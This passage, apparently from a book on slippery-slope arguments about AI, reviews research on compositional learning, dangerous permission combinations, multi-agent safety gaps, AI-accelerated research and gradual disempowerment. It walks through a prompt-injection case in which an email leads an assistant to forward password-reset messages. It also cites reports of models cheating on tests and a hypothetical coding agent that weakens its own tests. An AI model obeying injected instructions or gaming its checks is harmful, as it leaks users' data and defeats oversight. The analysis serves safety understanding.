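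The clearest failure comes from Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* They trained models with about 45 million parameters to perform two operations on strings of five characters. One operation replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. Every problem had two steps, but the original training data only included problems that used the same operation twice. The models got 0% right on mixed problems, which required one operation followed by the other. Reinforcement learning did not help, even when the models practiced on mixed problems. But when mixed problems made up 2.5% of the original training data, the models got 75% right.

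Ni and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability Q before reinforcement learning. Training of this kind rewards correct answers but also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. At the ideal end of such training, the probability of a correct answer is

Qa / (1 − Q + Qa)

where a is a number greater than 1 that grows as the penalty gets weaker. If a is 20, a model that was right 10% of the time ends up right 69% of the time, and one that was right 1% of the time ends up at 17%. A model that was never right stays at zero. Real models rarely give a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, but for a long answer it can be so small that the model never produces one in practice, and then there is nothing to reward. A few examples of the combination can therefore matter a great deal, because they give the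 model its first successes.

A model can also be fairly good at two skills and still fail to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills often brought models above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a more natural combination of skills. They wrote biographies of thousands of invented people. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to recall facts from biographies it had seen in training and to find facts in a text supplied with the question. Some questions required both skills. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model had to read who the editor was and then remember the partner. The researchers tested the model on chains of relations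 that appeared in the combined training questions, on new chains of familiar relations, and on chains containing a relation that no training question had used.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills only | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning on separate skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
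| Imitation of combined answers only | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Imitation of separate and combined answers | 80% | 63% | 43% |

More practice on the separate skills barely changed the results, but practice on combined questions roughly doubled them, even for relations the model had never had to use in a question. A model that had learned only one of the two skills benefited much less from the same practice. Direct imitation of combined answers worked best on familiar chains but worst on new relations, which suggests the model was memorizing patterns. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is uniquely necessary for new combinations, but in their own results, imitation of a broader mix of examples came fairly close, which weakens this claim.

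Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, also found that practice on combinations mattered more than practice on parts. They trained a model to apply string functions three at a time, and it got 4.8% of new four-step combinations right. This rose to 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single functions, and to 42.6% after the same amount of reinforcement learning on three-step combinations instead. They then removed a third of the functions from the reinforcement learning. Performance on deeper combinations largely recovered when they put those functions back inside combinations, but improved little when they put them back as isolated exercises.

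It is less clear how many examples of combined skills a model must see before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills more generally. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model single functions. They report that reinforcement learning on these alone failed to teach it to apply one function to the result of another, but reinforcement learning on simple combinations did. The model could then combine more than two functions, and it could combine skills in a different task if it already had the separate skills for that task.

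*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found a stricter condition. A model was given arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results only if it had first imitated worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that Yuan's model could practice on short combinations, which it would sometimes solve by luck, while a model that starts with three to five parts may almost never earn a reward. This would fit the formula above.

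There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can build new strategies out of simple steps. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model first learned from chains of basic symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, it solved problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more attempts. But the model had already seen steps follow one another in its earlier training.

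Once a model can combine two parts, it can often combine three. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the other. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems, with accuracy of 69% rather than 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 78% rather than 58% for one with 30 billion. The link was essential, since the small model did worse on standard tests when trained on problems merely placed side by side than when trained on single problems. Linked problems are also plentiful, since 12,000 ordinary problems can form about 144 million ordered pairs.

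Extra examples of the parts can even make a model worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 openly available models examples of two small tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with a few examples of both together. Most of the models did worse at the combined task as they were given more examples of the single tasks, often because they performed only one of the two. Most of these models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

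The experiments show that a model does poorly on new combinations of skills if it lacks one of the skills required, and that a model with all of them may still fail until it has practiced combining some. A model does not have to learn the individual skills before the combinations. Kong's model learned to perform single functions from training on three-step combinations alone.

This weakens both alarm based on a list of skills and reassurance based on a failed test. A model that cannot combine its skills today may need very little practice to start. Fifty combined questions were enough to improve Cheng's model significantly. A developer could add that much practice to a minor update without intending to teach anything dangerous, and the model's scores on the separate skills might hardly change.

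The experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks. Leading commercial models learn from vast amounts of text and practice on long tasks in which skills constantly occur together, so they are unlikely to be stuck at 0%. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows that they can combine many skills without a person's help. For such models, it is more useful to know which combinations remain unreliable, but we can't learn that from the small experiments.

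### Permissions that are dangerous together

People can also combine parts by connecting a model to tools. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving the same AI agent permission to read private data, take in content from untrusted sources and send information out, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and send messages. An attacker sends the owner an email containing an instruction to find any password-reset messages and forward them to another address. Language models have trouble distinguishing their owner's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so the assistant may do as the attacker asks. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The assistant read an email, searched the inbox and sent a message, all of which its owner had allowed, and no part of the system obviously malfunctioned.

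Removing any one of the three permissions blocks this attack. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the assistant, and without a way to send information out the data cannot leave. A company that tested each permission alone, or even each pair, would never see a leak. If it grants the permissions one at a time, the third seems as small a step as the other two, but it makes the attack possible.

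This affects how to calculate the difference each permission makes. Suppose the chance of a leak is 10% a year with all three permissions and close to zero with any two. If the company is certain to grant the other two, refusing any one permission lowers the chance by about ten percentage points. The order in which the permissions came doesn't matter, so the company can withhold whichever one it needs least.

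In October 2025, Meta turned the warning into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting files as well as sending them out.

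The rule is easy to apply before a system is built, but it doesn't make every pair of properties safe. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and can change files might follow an instruction on a page to delete them, even if none of the files is private. The properties are also easy to miscount. An agent that can read an inbox has access to both private data and untrusted content. An agent that can open web pages can also send information out, by putting stolen data in the address it requests. And if two agents share a folder, one may read the private data while the other sends it out, so together they have all three properties even though each obeys the rule.

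### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Attackers can combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them would reliably do alone. A group of agents can also produce a worse result without any attacker, even when all of them are copies of the same model with the same goal.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same one. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less.

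No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between saving lives and keeping to the budget, and the researchers compared what a team chose with what the same model chose alone.

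With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In another task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could therefore find almost no difference between an agent and a team on one task and a large difference on the next.

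Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each programmer had its own module to write. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem if they did. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behavior, since an agent that rewrites other people's work can cause trouble, but in the team it left no agent responsible for the safety of the whole program.

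Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program and noticed the harm, the difference was still 17 points. When they also adjusted for whether any agent had tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4. Together, these behaviors account for 84% of the gap in a statistical sense. They explain much less in the news task, where they consistently account for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The researchers also used another Claude model to identify the behaviors, and it had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its classifications.

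Experiments with the teams' structure give more direct support. In some, the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Across the models, this safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, though the effect varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document, written by the manager at the start, that set out what safety required of the whole system. The document alone helped modestly. It seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules, but they did not test more or find more problems.

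Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. In some runs, programmers reviewed one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. In others, they shared a group chat, or each was told it was personally responsible for overall safety. The group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Making everyone responsible apparently had much less effect than making one agent responsible and giving it the power to act.

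In another set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for the other models.

The results refute the inference that a team of AI agents must be safe because one agent was. The company in the sepsis task differed from the single agent only in having eight more copies of the same model and a division of labor. The study does not show that teams are generally unsafe, since it covers only Claude models and uses tasks designed to force a trade-off. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when the alternative is to let patients die, but harder to justify for every trade-off between safety and cost.

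### What a composition argument has to show

The company with the coding agent might consider giving it three permissions: to edit the tests used to judge its work, to choose which results to build on, and to start new training runs. Each permission may be safe enough if people control the other two tasks. An agent with all three could weaken a test, accept a result that should have failed, and train the next model on it before anyone looked.

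A critic who wants to argue well from this possibility has to show that one agent, or several that share their work, would hold all three permissions at once. The critic also needs a reason to expect the agent to use them this way. Evidence that models cheat on tests, such as METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, would help, and so would evidence that agents make the kind of mistake an independent test is meant to catch. If the company keeps a second set of tests that the agent cannot change, the danger may be small even with all three permissions.

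The critic should then say which permission to refuse. Here the best choice is probably the right to edit the tests, since the company can withhold it and still let the agent do most of the work. Refusing a permission achieves little if the agent can easily find a substitute, as when it is blocked from one website but can get the same information from another.

Even then, the critic must show that something, such as competition or habit, would lead the company to grant the third permission. If the company could easily stop at two, the first permission does not put it on a slippery slope.

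Testing each part separately would miss the danger in this example, because it arises only when the agent uses one permission to undo a safeguard on another. The company therefore has to test the assembled system, and test it again when it adds a tool, an agent or a permission, even if the addition has passed its own tests. A developer that sells its model cannot do this for every customer, because customers connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. A limit on combinations, like the Rule of Two, has an advantage over testing here because customers can follow it without knowing what each combination would do.

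## Feedback and dependence: how the ability to stop could be lost

Suppose the critic has shown that the company will probably grant the coding agent all three permissions. The company can still reply that it will take one back at the first sign of trouble. To answer this, the critic needs Walton's loss-of-control premise, that past some point the company can no longer stop. People who make slippery slope arguments about AI often assume such a point exists without explaining what would create it.

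Feedback could remove the ability to stop if AI systems sped up AI research so much that dangerous systems arrived before anyone could decide to halt the work. Dependence could do the same if people relied on AI so heavily that they could no longer manage without it. Feedback might take months and dependence decades, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### The feedback ratio

Suppose researchers improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system helps them find another r units of improvement. Those bring r × r more, and so on. If r, the feedback ratio, is below 1, the total is

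1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

A ratio of 0.5 gives a total of 2 units, and 0.9 gives 10. From 1 upward the total has no limit.

Small changes in r matter much more when r is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 2 units to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. A company could therefore see little effect from several small increases and be wrong to expect the same from the next one.

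The formula gives the size of the total but not how long it takes to reach. If r is 1 and each round of improvement takes a year, the total grows by one unit a year, which is ordinary steady progress. People lose the chance to intervene only if the rounds are also short compared with the time they need to notice a problem and act.

### Where the comparison with fission fails

In uranium, r is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* applies the comparison to AI systems that build smarter AI systems, which build even smarter ones. The paper is right that r could pass 1 smoothly, without any single discovery that looked special.

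But unlike fissions, which all work the same way, each discovery changes what is left to discover. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so r can fall over time. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with each round, the total is about 8.4 units, less than the 10 that a constant r of 0.9 would give. Evidence that r is above 1 today would therefore not show that AI is about to run away. The ratio can also rise for a while if someone finds a method that makes a new set of improvements easy.

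This gives limited comfort. The chain reaction in a uranium bomb also ends, because the explosion scatters the fuel, but by then it has done its damage. For AI, the question is how capable systems would become before r dropped below 1.

The comparison also makes the danger look easier to measure than it is. Physicists can measure the neutron number before it reaches 1, but nobody has directly measured r for AI research. But AI companies do have a rough equivalent of the neutron-absorbing rods that reactor operators can push in. They decide how many chips their researchers and AI agents may use, and fewer chips mean fewer experiments.

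The argument of the book that the text accompanies requires only that AI systems keep improving, at whatever speed, until they surpass people. Rejecting the whole comparison therefore does not refute it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. They studied data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain this. It tentatively attributed 80% of the increase in pace to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck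 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica adds that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the acceleration shows up mainly in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

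Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted it to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. METR may well have a stronger case than it could publish, but readers cannot verify that.

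Employees' output also suggests a speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. An eightfold increase in code therefore does not necessarily mean an eightfold speed-up.

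Two critics think that METR gave AI too much credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use for experiments. Ideas are worth little without experiments to test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

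software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research labor and compute both double, progress doubles. If AI doubles effective labor while compute stays the same, progress rises by only 46%, and even ten times as much labor gives only 3.5 times the progress. After counting the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. That would still be a large effect, but a regulator could weaken it by limiting research compute, which Tadepalli proposes based on this result.

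The other critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, suspects that Anthropic caught up. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The best models' rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Nobody credited that jump to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate rose by a similar factor, perhaps because the same technique reached Anthropic later.

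If Anthropic sped up because it adopted a technique late, its pace should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless something else becomes scarce. A single doubling is consistent with both explanations. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist did not, including the interviews. But it also acknowledged that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so each explanation may be right about part of the period.

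Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the automation of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic did not recognize the crossing even though it was specifically monitoring for it.

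### The fall in pretraining loss

A second set of data comes from OpenAI. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss is low if it gives high probability to the pieces that actually come next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. A perplexity of 2, for example, means the model is as uncertain as someone predicting a fair coin toss.

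In November 2026, OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by 2% a year before February and at a rate of 14% a year afterward.

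The bend in this graph came as AI agents were rapidly taking over research work, so AI feedback might explain it. A LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace and the results arrived together. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation has to account for the bend better than this one does.

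That standard seems fair. The long stall before February also supports the account. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Almost any recovery looks dramatic when compared with such a weak period. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

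Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss barely changed. A flat curve is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped, and we can't tell from a steep curve alone what caused it.

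### Would the speed-up keep growing?

A doubled pace does not measure r. Power tools may double a carpenter's output once without helping anyone build better power tools. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore distinguishes the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research completely from the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first and moderately support the second.

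Davidson assesses the second by dividing the feedback into three stages. More capable models supply more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The feedback ratio, r, depends on all three stages, so a weak one can cancel a strong one. If the first stage doubled in strength but a shortage of compute halved the strength of the second, r would not change.

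The first stage turned out to be much stronger than Davidson had expected, since a moderate gain in capability brought a lot of extra labor. For the second stage, the doubled pace of progress refutes some economists' prediction that scarce compute would block almost any gain from extra labor. Compute could still become the limit later, and some new methods may work only in very large training runs, which extra researchers can't replace. The third stage looks a little stronger than before. Davidson observes that if AI didn't cause the faster progress, the third stage must be stronger, because the same effort produced more progress. That follows for the past year, but a one-time gain, such as from reasoning training, would not show that effort will produce as much next year.

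Davidson concludes that whether progress runs away "could go either way". Even if it never does, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and thinks society could not handle that.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He starts from mathematics, where models went in three years from unreliable four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel says they did this even though they can't ask deep questions or found new fields. Mathematicians care about those abilities because they want to understand, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a method produces a better model, and a computer can check that. Years may also pass before anyone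 combines useful ideas that already exist. Patel cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing what to measure, since a system will exploit any measure that is slightly wrong. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also responds to the concern that better data might be a bottleneck, saying that a study found most of the improvement in datasets from 2019 to 2026 came from better filtering and artificially generated text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

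Patel's reply shows that AI research has more checkable goals than most work, but it is less convincing on Wu's main point. OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat for almost three years of rapid progress, so a company relying on it would have missed most of that progress. And when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the feedback to run out sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil calls the disputed scenario a "software-only singularity", in which compute stays fixed, data stays roughly fixed, and better AI uses both so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures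 Project puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. The two agreed that this gap matters less than it seems, because a 20% chance is already enough to require a plan.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also in November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has effects.

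Patel disagrees with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan less about the evidence so far than about what an AI company's measurable gains will lead to. Patel expects the gains to spread, as the transformer spread from translation to images. If the other three are right, r could be high for checkable work and much lower for everything else, and the wider world would have longer to respond. Much of METR's evidence concerns well-defined tasks, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

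### From rapid research to lost control

Even if the feedback ratio rose above 1, people could still stop the research, because it needs chips, electricity and data centers. AI companies did pause or delay training in 2026. Feedback threatens control by leaving people less time to decide. Six months can pass between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress would happen in that time, and in Erdil's scenario, a decade's worth would.

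*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes a similar point with bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible and then only hours to cover the dish. Whether AI would surprise people in the same way depends on what they can see early on. A biologist with a microscope would have noticed the colony much sooner, and evaluators inside AI companies, like those from METR, are supposed to provide similar early warning.

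In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. The gap widens whenever the systems' abilities grow faster than people's means of control. They warn that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have been stronger than they needed to be, and that a gap of constant size may already be unsafe. Anyone who argues that feedback would lead to a loss of control therefore has to name the safeguard that would fail and show that people could not replace it in time.

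A company could protect itself by making the rounds slower. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which still allows self-improvement with oversight. If every new generation had to wait for a review by people who understood it, each round would take at least as long as the review. The company could then stop between rounds even if r were well above 1. This works only while the reviewers can still judge the work, and they could lose that ability through dependence on AI even without explosive growth.

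### *Gradual Disempowerment*, premise by premise

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their civilization even if AI improves gradually and no AI system ever plots against them. It is the most detailed argument from dependence and has four main premises.

The first is that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly because these need human work. Anyone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer has earned money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People also steer the economy deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and their choice of employer. But the paper argues that the need for their work matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody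 has seen a society without it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted.

One objection is that many people have influence without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to offend them, but their societies still depend on other people's work. Norway receives a great deal of money from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil. Several oil-rich monarchies need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. These examples suggest that strong institutions can survive when a state needs its people less, but none shows what would happen if a state hardly needed anyone.

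The second premise is that replacing people with AI is attractive to each person or company that does it. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe taxes and social security contributions on human workers, and must follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. A less obvious pressure is what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it and employers will spend less on training, so replacing people becomes more necessary even before AI can do the job well.

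One objection is that labor's share of GDP stayed near 60% through a century of automation, as machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. The paper argues that earlier machines were narrow. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do, whereas AI may come to do both. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, though it assumes that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all mental work. If AI remained much worse at open-ended tasks, people could keep moving to those. A government can also change the incentive to replace people, for example by taxing AI work like human work or by requiring every company to adopt human oversight at once.

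The third premise is that societal systems reinforce one another's failures. Citizens might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. The friendlier laws that resulted would make these companies even richer.

Jedlička's complaint that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse is strongest here. People who lose their jobs can still vote, organize and sue, and one system can correct another. A defender of the paper could reply that AI weakens these corrections too, since a strike has no force if the employer can do without the strikers. This is plausible for strikes but weaker for votes, which count the same whether or not the voter has a job.

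The feedback ratio applies here too. If every unit of influence that people lose causes the loss of another half unit elsewhere, the total loss levels off at twice the original. A limited loss would lead to disempowerment only if the ratio stayed close to 1 or above it. The lobbying example shows that the feedback can run in the harmful direction, but not how strong it is.

The final premise is that recovery becomes harder over time, until the loss is permanent. The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or even necessities, because AI systems outbid them. The first outcome could hide the approach of the second, since the economy would be growing quickly and few people would feel an urgent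 need to act. Past tyrannies depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but an economy run by AI might be able to continue without meeting those needs.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that heavy delegation could gradually weaken human agency, but argue that delegation alone does not show permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing an AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They reasonably ask anyone who predicts a permanent loss to explain separately how each of these would stop working. The paper's defenders would presumably reply that such rights depend on the leverage described in its first premise, but then the whole argument would rest on a premise that past cases only partly support.

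An invented example shows how recovery could become harder without anyone noticing. A hospital has 100 doctors who can diagnose a certain disease without AI. Each year 10% of those remaining retire or lose the skill, and the hospital trains no replacements. No single year's loss looks alarming, but after seven years fewer than half are left. If it takes five years to train a new doctor, the hospital cannot quickly return to diagnosing the disease without AI, even if all its managers want to. It could have avoided this by training a few doctors each year, so the example supports some protection of skills more clearly than refusing AI.

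### How much people already delegate

If this argument is right, delegation should be rising, and inside AI companies it clearly is. Patel's essay quotes Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

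These figures show a trend but not its cause. Delegation is a driver in Walton's sense only if handing over one task makes people more likely to hand over the next. The figures would be the same if nobody formed a habit and the models became good enough for more tasks. In that case, refusing one delegation would not make later ones less likely. The spending figure is even harder to interpret, because it could rise if researchers gave the agents more tasks, longer tasks or more computing power for each task.

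Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If people delegate more and more between model releases, habit or growing trust is probably the cause. If delegation jumps with each new model and stays flat in between, the models' greater ability is the more likely cause. A company could also give some randomly chosen teams an agent a few months before the others, then check whether those teams still delegated more once everyone had it.

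Until somebody does this, extrapolations deserve caution. Mowshowitz cites a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has nearly automated it by the end of that year. The projection is consistent with other forecasts. But the increase from 1% to 26% may have come from the tasks that were easiest to hand over, and the remaining tasks may require judgment that models still lack.

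### Unable to stop, or unwilling

METR encountered a form of dependence while trying to compare how quickly software developers work with and without AI. According to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which reproduces METR's text, significantly more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers.

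This is evidence that the developers did not want to stop, which is different from being unable to. They may have been able to write the code by hand but considered it a waste of time, as an accountant might refuse to work without a spreadsheet. Likewise, in the heroin example, pleasure makes Alice unwilling to stop at first, and withdrawal later makes her unable to.

Surveys and prices can measure how unwilling people are to stop using AI. For example, METR could have estimated how much developers disliked working without AI by offering them different amounts of money to do it. Finding out whether people are unable to stop requires testing what happens when the AI is gone, including whether staff can do the work, how long it takes them and what breaks. Rising use and people's enthusiasm for their agents don't show that society can no longer turn back.

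Unwillingness can still matter, because if nobody ever wants to stop, the later steps will happen even if people could prevent them. But Douglas's objection applies here, since people with years of experience may be right to want to continue. The critic has to show that they are mistaken, for instance because the benefits are immediate while the loss of skill stays hidden until an emergency. A critic who can show that people are unable to stop doesn't need this argument, because those people are in danger even if they come to see the risk clearly.

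To find out which problem it has, the company with the coding agent could switch the agent off for two weeks each year and have the staff run the training pipeline themselves. If they manage it, even slowly, the company is still able to stop. Otherwise, it should restore those skills before it grants another permission. The drill would be expensive, and it would not test the fear that a competitor would get ahead during a permanent halt, since the planned halt lasts only two weeks.

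## How allowing one step makes the next more likely

People who can still stop may go on because the first step has changed what the next one costs, who supports it or how it looks. Volokh cataloged the ways this can happen. In his examples, the first step (A) is usually a modest law and the next (B) a stronger one.

### Six mechanisms

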